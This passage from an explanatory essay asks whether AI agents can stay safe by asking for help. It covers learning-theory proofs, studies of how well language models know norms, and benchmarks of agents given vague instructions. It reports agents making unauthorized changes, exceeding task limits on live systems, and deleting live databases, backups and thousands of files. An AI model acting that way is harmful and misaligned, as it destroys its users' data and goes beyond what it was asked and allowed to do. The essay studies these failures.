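The surrounding instructions can also make a large difference. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning (2026)* tested an instruction that makes the model state its goal before it starts reasoning. With this instruction alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt, like those companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

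### Reminding an agent to look

The car-wash question is about whether a plan will work, so it tests the factual filter more than the value filter. *Task Success Is Not Enough (2026)* comes closer to testing both, with 201 office tasks in which an agent could make changes the user hadn't authorized. Across 11 models, unauthorized side effects occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where the agent achieved its goal. They were most common when instructions were ambiguous, but also occurred in 8.4% of runs with traps that involved no ambiguity. Agents made more of these errors when one change affected another or when several tools were connected, which suggests that many agents, like R1, failed to trace a change to its effects.

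Looking for information can have side effects too. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) describes 60 artificial worlds in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the necessary change impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 played perfectly when reading had no such effect. When it did, these models and the older GPT-4o-mini read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of games. A fifth model, DeepSeek Flash, rarely did.

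Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes in the three newer models. Repeating the reminder on every record prevented most of them, and worked as well as notes specifying exactly what each record would lock. So the models could work out the consequence themselves, but did so reliably only when prompted to look for it each time. None of the reminders helped GPT-4o-mini.

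This makes Herd's standing instruction to check before doing "anything I might hate" look less dependable, since a model could understand the instruction and still fail to apply it at the right step. Repeating it before each action might help, and would be easy. But Zhang's reminder concerned one known kind of consequence. To get a similar benefit in someone's home or office, designers would have to remind the agent of the kinds of things people care about there.

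## Can it be proved that an agent may ask rarely and still be safe?

An agent that asked before every action would be about as safe as the answers it got, but of little use. Some researchers in learning theory, the mathematics of how programs learn from data, have proved, under certain assumptions, that an agent can ask often at first and then less and less while staying nearly as safe as the person it consults. Some of these assumptions take the place of knowledge about human values.

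### Multiplying the risks

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who stands in for the principal and shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, which here means any harm that nobody can repair, such as a crashed car or a serious medical error.

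The agent has to get through every round, so its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs. If each payoff is 99.9%, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only about 37%.

Most learning theory adds up payoffs instead, and requires only that the average loss shrink towards zero. By that standard, an agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds does very well. But if each mistake carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent would have about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

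The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's performance and its own:

> Regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs

If the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.97, the regret is 0.02. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes its payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

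### Ten thousand unrelated cases

In general, an agent that asks rarely can't be guaranteed safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent, given enough rounds, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In their proof, each situation is a point on a line and the agent has two possible actions. They cut the line into many equal sections and choose the safe action in each one independently, as if by coin toss. The mentor knows the safe action in every section. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. A wrong guess is slightly dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges.

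Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Even if they add an average risk of only one in 40,000 each, the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

The proof needs more sections than questions, but fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, because danger must rise gradually from the edges, each mistake would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 60% chance of staying safe.

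If a person's wishes followed no pattern, an agent would have to ask about each thing separately. An agent that knew she treasured old letters, for example, couldn't infer whether she also treasured diaries or photographs. Asking can replace knowledge of her values only to the extent that her answers carry over to things the agent hasn't asked about.

### When answers carry over

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a policy class is a set of such rules. Roughly, a class is learnable if its rules cannot produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the owner of the storage room keeps everything above a certain age, but the agent doesn't know that age. Under any such rule, the owner would never keep a 10-year-old object and discard a 50-year-old one, so the agent learns about other objects from each answer too.

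The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of situations for which its rules can produce every pattern of answers. It is 1 for the age rules and 10,000 for the coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent's regret and rate of asking can both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class with a finite VC dimension and nobody can target the agent's weak spots too precisely. For the case where an adversary can choose every situation, they require a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. The age rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension if age can take any value in a range.

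The second assumption is local generalization, which means that what was safe in a similar case is probably safe here:

> Difference in safety between the mentor's action here and the mentor's action in a similar case ≤ L × distance between the cases

The number L sets how quickly an old answer becomes unreliable as cases grow less alike. If the owner threw out newspapers from 1998, for example, throwing out newspapers from 1999 should be nearly as safe. Without the assumption that answers carry over to similar cases, the agent can fail even when the policy class has a finite VC dimension.

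Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight.
2. In each round, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up the action that the candidate recommends.
3. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
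4. Before acting, it looks for a similar case, among those it has stored, in which the mentor took the recommended action. If it finds one that is close enough, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks, copies the mentor and stores the new case.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check in step 4 limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If the agent makes 200 mistakes and each adds at most one in 100,000 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.2%. The agent uses a stricter test of similarity when it expects to run for longer, so its total risk can approach zero even though it keeps making mistakes.

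Unlike a KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, this agent saves questions by accepting mistakes in situations where a mistake does little damage.

### Mistakes that close off the future

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the mentor would have reached better ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. It illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only guess and can't undo its choice, but a mentor can show it which action to take.

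The newer proof compares the reward the agent collects on its own path with the reward the mentor would have collected on theirs. Some earlier definitions of success would include an agent in Hell, because it does as well as anyone can there. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had proved that an agent could avoid such traps by asking for help, but only for a finite number of environments with finitely many states. The newer proof allows infinitely many states and doesn't require the agent to meet the same situation twice.

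Plaut and colleagues show that any agent that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor over a long run. Suppose an agent has a total added risk of 0.1% over 10,000 steps, each with a reward of at most 1. Its expected loss of reward compared with the mentor is then at most about 10, or 0.001 per step. As the run gets longer, this average loss and the rate of asking both approach zero.

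However, they approach it very slowly if situations differ in many ways. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the limit on the number of questions in T decisions is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation.

| Features | Share of a million decisions the agent may ask about | Decisions before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
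| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, so an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. But if each of the many things people care about adds a feature, the theorem guarantees almost no reduction in questions on any realistic timescale. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it needs.

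### Agents that expect the worst

Other proofs use Bayesian agents, which spread their belief over many models of the world and revise it as they learn. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers only its most probable models, taking just enough of them to cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, then picks the plan whose worst result is best. It hands control to a mentor if every plan looks worthless, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

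Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. Suppose the agent has never burned a letter. One of its possible models matches the real world exactly until a letter burns, then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before then can count against this model, so a pessimist that takes the model seriously won't burn a letter.

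The required pessimism can be extreme. If the agent initially gives that model a one-in-a-million probability, it must be 99.999999% pessimistic for the proof to guarantee a risk below 1%.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same caution to an agent that only tries to copy a person. The agent keeps several models of what the person would do, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. It asks the person with the remaining probability. If one model gives a 70% chance that the person would discard a box rather than keep it, and another gives 50%, the agent discards it with probability 50%, keeps it with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%.

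Cohen and colleagues prove that events that would be very unlikely with a person in charge remain unlikely with an agent that imitates that person. Their proof assumes that one of the agent's models describes the person exactly, which they admit is often unrealistic. In their toy example, an agent learned to imitate a human travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, who would leave if the choices stopped suiting them. It started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent and asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a restaurant in about three steps in eight, so the agent asked for help with roughly 4% of their requests.

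*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes the latest agent of this kind. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that it could also receive a huge loss, −L. Once it has been receiving high rewards, trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a great deal. If L is a million, it hands control to a mentor by the time it puts the chance of suffering that loss forever at about two in a million. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how quickly the agent catches up with the best of several mentors.

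Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause any event that a short enough computer program can recognize, though a mentor might be. But the L required for this guarantee doubles with every extra bit in the program. Ruling out a harm that takes 100 more bits to describe therefore requires an L about 10³⁰ times as large, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious about everything else. This could be a serious limitation if the things people care about are as hard to specify as Yudkowsky's rescue wish suggests.

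None of these Bayesian agents needs a list of what people value, because each treats novelty as a warning. But they can't tell a good new event from a bad one. In principle, an office assistant built this way could be as wary of its first green stapler as of its first burned letter. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also can't be computed exactly, and it might build a successor that lacks its caution.

### What the agent must know beforehand

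The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian calculations over every possible world, but their designers have to supply more.

| Ingredient | Does the agent need to have it? |
|---|---|
| A policy class that includes the mentor's policy | Yes |
| The distance to the nearest relevant past case | Yes |
| The number of features that describe a situation | Yes, to set the test of similarity |
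| The features themselves | No, suitable ones only have to exist |
| L, the rate at which old answers become unreliable | No, it only has to exist |
| How likely each action is to cause a catastrophe | No |

The last row supports the reply that an agent can simply ask. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent behaves the same way whatever the payoffs, so the guarantee covers every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Nobody has to tell the agent that burning the letters, unlike burning the newspapers, would be a catastrophe.

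However, the agent's measure of distance has to reflect that difference. A box of old letters is much like a box of old bills in size, weight and colour. If the measure places them close together and the owner has thrown out bills before, the agent may throw out the letters without asking. The theorem rules this out by assuming that cases close together are similarly safe.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart. So whoever supplies the measure needs to know which differences matter, such as the one between a bill and a letter from a relative. A measure that gave weight to every difference, even the colour of the string, wouldn't miss the ones that matter, but it would make nearly every box look unfamiliar.

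Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent can detect unfamiliar situations more easily than it can work out all the relevant features. But their proof requires perfect detection, which they describe as a major open problem.

Choosing the policy class also requires some knowledge of values. If the owner's decisions depend on who wrote a letter, and no candidate policy takes that into account, the agent may keep making mistakes however often it asks. But the class can be very broad. The class of rules that add up weighted scores for 100 features has a VC dimension of only 101, even though it allows any weights. So the designers need only broad value knowledge to choose the features, and the agent can learn how much each one counts.

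### What the mentor must supply

In these theorems, asking means letting the mentor choose the action. The agent doesn't pose a clarifying question, so it doesn't have to work out which consequence is worth mentioning. The mentor takes on that part of the frame problem, and the agent only has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar.

Cohen and Hutter see an advantage in this. A mentor might not recognize that a complicated plan leads to disaster, but people may still trust the mentor not to carry out such a plan by accident. Asking "What would you do?" can therefore be safer than asking "May I do this?" Asking what the mentor would do is less useful when the agent is considering something no mentor could do or judge.

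The guarantees are also only as good as the mentor. A mentor who runs a 0.1% risk in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely, and an agent with the same chance has no regret. Plaut and colleagues think a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they think it may be better not to build the system.

The theorems limit how often the agent asks, but they don't count the mentor's time against its performance. The total number of questions can keep growing even as the rate falls. Even with one feature, the limit allows about 32,000 questions in the first million decisions and a million in the first 100 million.

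Two papers from October 2026 drop some of these assumptions. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, the agent pays for expert answers and learns to correct them. The paper puts an upper bound on how much worse the agent does than an ideal one that already knows the best corrections, assuming that the corrections follow a fixed pattern for each expert. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* studies several agents that share one person's limited attention. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, since the person can answer while it works, but this increases the demand on the person's attention.

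In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has nobody to ask and must either follow an existing policy or do nothing. They prove that if the agent tries the policy without first checking how unfamiliar the situation is, its expected loss can be infinite. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out when the policy works, and should always do nothing. In more familiar situations, it can learn cautiously by itself. Like Byrnes's cautious agent, though, it relies on inaction being safe.

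## Do language models already have the knowledge that asking requires?

An agent needs a rough idea of what people care about before it can choose sensible questions. A language model may have learned this in training, since people have written at length about heirlooms, privacy, noisy neighbours and other things they care about. If so, the objection that asking requires prior knowledge is correct but doesn't rule out asking, because an agent built on such a model has that knowledge before anyone gives it a task.

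### Pointing instead of listing

Shah said in 2021 that GPT-3 already contained plenty of information about human values, possibly more than he did. He thought designers would have to try very hard to keep such information out.

Byrnes explained why this matters for how much work designers have to do. He suspected that Armstrong was picturing a long list of things a person cares about, such as keeping her teeth, watching football and having a pretty view. If each item took the designers the same effort, an agent careful enough to avoid upsetting her would need nearly the whole list, so the designers might as well finish it.

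Byrnes thought an AI could instead watch a lot of YouTube videos and form a decent concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial. The designers would then make it want to do only things that fit that concept. If the norms were more complicated, the AI would have to watch more videos, but making it want to follow the norms would take no more effort.

In 2026, a forum commenter applied similar reasoning to language models, arguing that Yudkowsky's conclusion about safe wishes doesn't hold for an AI that has already read trillions of words, including accounts of people rescuing grandmothers from burning buildings. In the commenter's view, designers can point to the relevant part of what the AI has learned, and ordinary language is the best way to do it. The commenter estimated that human values amount to roughly a gigabyte of data, and doubted that anyone could write that out by hand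 correctly on the first try.

This reply is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that human values are complex. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* measures that complexity by the length of the shortest message that would describe all of a person's judgments, and holds that this message is finite but long. A system that already contains the information may need only a much shorter message, just as someone in a library needs only a shelf mark to find a book.

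### Knowing and wanting

In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky objects to people who cite his essay as proof that he and his institute, MIRI, expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He calls that claim obviously false and points out that the Outcome Pump isn't even an AI. He writes that the complexity of human values matters because of what designers would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

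An older argument of his did concern knowledge, however, and it is almost exactly the counterargument to asking. He imagined an AI describing two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which would destroy her music collection. An AI that didn't know music was valuable might not mention the loss, and it couldn't get around this by reporting every effect, because it would never finish.

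In a later forum exchange, one participant replied that GPT-3 already understood people well enough to pick out the music collection. A defender of Yudkowsky's position agreed that it could handle such problems, and expected AIs to learn a fairly good concept of what people want without much trouble. The two sides therefore nearly agreed about the knowledge needed to choose ordinary questions.

Yudkowsky's point about wanting is a weaker objection to an agent that asks. As in Herd's proposal, such an agent can keep its knowledge of people's values in its world model and use it only to choose questions, so it doesn't have to want the music to survive. But an agent that wanted only to get the grandmother out would have no reason to mention the music, even though it would know just as much about music. Designers still have to make the agent want to raise what the principal would mind, because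 that desire doesn't come automatically with the knowledge.

Picking out the right concept may also be harder than the commenter suggests. Human writing contains what people value, what they claim to value and what they put up with, and a model could learn all three. Yudkowsky's defender expected the learned concept to be closer to what people think they want than to what they would want if they were more like the people they wished to be. That could be disastrous if an agent pursued the concept as hard as it could, but an agent that used a slightly wrong concept only to choose questions would ask some silly ones and miss some it should ask.

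The misses could become more common if the agent looked for plans that didn't require it to ask a question. Another participant in the 2021 discussion warned that an AI searching for plans that satisfy written criteria will tend to find ones that violate criteria nobody wrote down. Similarly, an agent that searched for plans in which it saw no problem might settle on one whose harm it couldn't recognize. Choosing a plan on other grounds and checking it afterwards would be safer.

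### How well do models know people in general?

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), researchers combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average ratings. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer than at least 96% of participants.

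The models had an advantage in this comparison because they were predicting an average, while the participants gave their own opinions. But a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, gave 320 people and six models the same estimating task, and the models were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

The direction of a model's error matters for an agent deciding what to ask. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. An agent making this error would ask a needless question. GPT-4.5 also rated kissing at the movies 7.41, while people rated it 4.57, and an error in that direction could lead an agent to act without asking. All four models overrated kissing at the movies, and their errors generally went in the same direction, so checking with a second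 model would catch fewer mistakes than if the models' errors were independent. People's errors differ from the models', and the follow-up got its best estimates by combining human and model judgments.

Detection also requires knowing how much people's feelings vary around the average. The assistant with the holiday photograph needed to know that 40 parents in 100 would be upset, not that the average parent was mildly in favour. Suppose people's feelings about some action follow a bell curve, with an average one point above neutral and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one point. About 16% of people would then object. A model that got the average right but halved the spread would put the figure at 2.3%. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question, an agent should ask when the chance of an objection is above roughly 5%, so this model would fail to ask when it should.

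Models seem to underestimate how much people vary. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' and people's judgments of how those who break a social norm, and those who witness it, would feel and act. Every model's answers varied less than people's. The models also overestimated how readily people punish and intervene. This would tend to make them ask extra questions, which might partly make up for the lack of variety.

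### Where general knowledge runs out

The results for Americans don't carry over well to the rest of the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies to test how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could estimate each society's average. The predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones.

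The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5, although the two ran with different reasoning settings. The survey relied on volunteers, mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

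The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. That would be a problem for an office or household agent, whose work mostly involves ordinary things that people seldom think to write about.

Prompting in local languages helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the answers of three of the four models most resembled the ones they gave for the United States. An agent with no information about where its principal comes from may therefore default to something like American norms.

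Research on moral attitudes shows a similar pattern. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with international surveys. The best models reached a correlation of about 0.90 on one survey covering 55 countries and 19 topics, but the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and only 0.61 for the others.

In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) used data from 90,802 people in 48 nations and found that models stereotyped non-Western populations, especially in the Middle East. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated Western moral concerns and underestimated non-Western ones. An agent with these errors would ask too many questions about moral concerns in Western countries and too few elsewhere.

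Models may also have learned the wrong norms for their own conduct, because most writing about how to behave concerns people. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged ways of dividing money between two players. They rated the same division most appropriate whether a person or a language model chose it, but overall rated the model's choices as less appropriate than a person's. Someone might likewise be happy for a friend to look through her old letters to decide which to keep, but dislike an AI doing the same.

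### One particular person

A model that knows a society well may still not know what a particular person in it thinks, because people within a society disagree. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that people's judgments varied too much within countries for a single national label to represent them. Some researchers have therefore tried to model individuals with digital twins, which are language models that use one person's past answers to predict how that person would answer new questions.

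Early results were encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans whose digital twins predicted their answers with about 72% accuracy. That was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies on people from this dataset, measuring 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared the twins with models given less information and with random answers. They calculated accuracy from the average distance between a prediction and the person's real answer, and used correlation to measure how well the predictions captured differences between people.

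| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with a language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 75% accuracy is less impressive because random answers are 63% accurate. The 500 answers made the predictions hardly more accurate than the model's guesses about people in general. They improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Most of these results came from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had a correlation above 0.232.

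The two measures can give different results because a twin may rank people correctly and still be wrong about each of them. Suppose one person rates her sense of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and another rates hers at 4. Predictions of 3 and 5 put them in the right order, but each is off by one point, the same error as predicting 3 for both.

A model's predictions about someone can also be accurate just because that person is typical. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality from what people had written, and found that the predictions mostly stayed close to population averages or to the models' own defaults. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.

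The twins also had trouble with unfamiliar situations. Many people stick with an option that has already been selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data, but did not do so in a new one.

These results count against having an agent act on its guess without asking. They do much less to weaken the case for asking, because the individual can then tell the agent their preference, as with the holiday photograph.

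These results suggest that the agent will need to ask quite specific questions. The learning-theory guarantees depended on answers carrying over to new cases, and here 500 answers carried over poorly. But many of the 500 came from personality and reasoning tests, which had little to do with the new studies' questions about hiring algorithms or streaming services. What someone wants done with her letters would probably reveal more about what she wants done with her diaries than those test answers would.

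### Knowledge that stays unused

Most of these studies told the model exactly which behaviour or question to consider. An agent in the middle of a task has to use the relevant knowledge without being told to.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested part of this difference. They first gave six models 12 moral scenarios from earlier research, in which the important features were easy to see. Nearly 600 people then compared the models' answers with those of laypeople. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any measure, and four were better at identifying what mattered morally, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each scenario. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the important features among irrelevant details. This time, several models were significantly worse than people at finding those features.

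Newer models may be less easily distracted. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions such as unrelated stories or old chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but had little effect on the content of the list. But the test measured consistency, so a model that overlooked the same feature both times would still do well. The researchers relied on earlier studies to show that models do well on simple scenarios. They also told the models to look for morally relevant features, which a person who wants a storage room cleared is unlikely to do.

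*Where Norms and References Collide* comes closer to ordinary work by testing whether models can use unstated norms to understand requests during tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving. For example, a guest who asks a robot for "the glass" on a crowded table doesn't want one that somebody else has drunk from. Even the strongest models tested had trouble applying such norms consistently, though any of them could presumably have explained why people don't share glasses with strangers.

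This gap is probably easier to close than a gap in knowledge, because designers can use repeated reminders like Zhang's. The agent would still have to ask its principal instead of deciding alone.

The argument from training therefore best answers the worry that an agent's world model must contain facts about what people care about. For common concerns in well-documented societies, developers get much of that knowledge as a by-product of teaching a model to predict text. The argument is weaker for people whose concerns seldom appear in writing, and these people may not find out that the agent should have asked until something has gone wrong. Developers still need to give the agent the right goal, though Byrnes's reasoning suggests that the goal could be fairly simple. The argument also doesn't justify letting an agent act without checking, since models still predict individuals far too poorly.

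## Do current AI agents ask about the right things?

A language model may know roughly what people care about and still fail to use that knowledge when it chooses what to ask. In 2026, several research groups tested this by giving AI agents incomplete instructions and recording when they asked questions, when they went ahead without asking, and what they changed. Most of the tests involve programming or office work, where a computer can check the result.

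### Unclear targets and dangerous mistakes

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task in building and running software, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on a program's code), silencing an alert or undoing a release. The researchers based each task on a real incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They wrote 32 versions of each task's instruction, 2,208 in all, without changing the task's files, tools or correct action.

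The versions differ in three ways, which the researchers varied separately:

- **Intent**, with four levels. The clearest instructions state exactly what to do, and the vaguest leave the agent to judge whether the user wants it to act now.
- **Target**, with four levels. The clearest instructions name a single object. The vaguest use a phrase like "the old one", which fits several.
- **Potential damage**, with two levels. The action affects either a contained area or a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

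The agents could run commands without approval. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had done the right thing, changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's harness, Codex. Stronger models have come out since.

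Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but potential damage barely affected how often they acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would be severe.

The researchers left some doubt about the intent or the target in 15 of every 16 prompts, so the agents nearly always had something to ask about. An agent that weighed the value of an answer would have reacted more strongly to the stakes, because the same doubt justifies a question only if a mistake would be bad enough.

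Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while danger prompts no question because it doesn't point to a missing fact. This also fits what happened when the intent became vaguer. In Claude Code, the share of runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question rose from 30% to 63%, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level, perhaps because the instruction gave it nothing definite to ask about.

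The researchers inferred this from the pattern of results and didn't test it separately. If they are right, the agents overlooked that when an action is dangerous, they still don't know whether the user accepts the risk. A user can easily answer "This will affect the live system. Shall I go ahead?" To ask it, an agent has to treat the user's attitude to the consequence as unknown, even when the instruction seems complete.

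In runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the model and harness. The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of all runs, but those shares were 27.0% to 46.3%. The clarity of the target mattered most. When agents acted, they did exactly the right thing in 67.9% of runs with the clearest targets and 8.6% of runs with the vaguest.

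DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs. It had the highest rate of safe, correct actions (36.8% of all runs) and the highest rate of actions on the wrong target (31.8%). A test that counted only successes would have ranked it first, even though it was the least cautious agent.

The harness also affected how often an agent asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking the user a more obvious option. If so, some agents that don't ask may have noticed the problem but lack an easy way to raise it.

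The agents exceeded the task's limits most often on live systems. They did so in 59.8% of runs involving deployment and network traffic and 77.2% of runs involving infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for other kinds of work. The researchers attribute this to shared controls, since changing one traffic rule can affect services that nobody mentioned. So these agents may simply have failed to foresee what their actions would change.

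### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, an AI agent erased the customer data of PocketOS, a company with a system that car-rental businesses rely on. Its founder, Jer Crane, said three months of data had disappeared in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). Crane blamed Cursor, the coding tool he was using, and the Claude Opus model that ran in it, but many people online blamed him.

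According to Ji and colleagues, the agent was reportedly working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it deleted the live database and its backups. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent then apologized. Wicho (2026), apparently describing the same incident in *Cruce de cables*, adds that the loss was temporary and that questionable cloud infrastructure contributed to it.

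An agent needs very little knowledge of human values to realize that a company wants to keep its customers' data. If this agent had asked whether to delete the live database, Crane would surely have said no. But to ask that, it would have had to notice that its command would reach the live system.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and deleted it. Backups restored only part of the data. As with the glue on the nursery floor, the missing knowledge was factual. An agent that is sure it is looking at test data has no reason to ask before deleting it.

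These accidents happen so fast that it is hard for anyone to step in. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person can't correct an agent partway through a nine-second mistake, so asking helps only if the agent asks before it acts. News reports don't show how common such accidents are, though, because they rarely cover agents that checked first.

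### Gaps that appear during the work

The instructions in UnderSpecBench are vague from the start, but in longer jobs an agent may discover only halfway through that it lacks information it needs. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice such gaps as they work. Half of the 300 tasks involve repairing or extending software, and the other half involve writing database queries.

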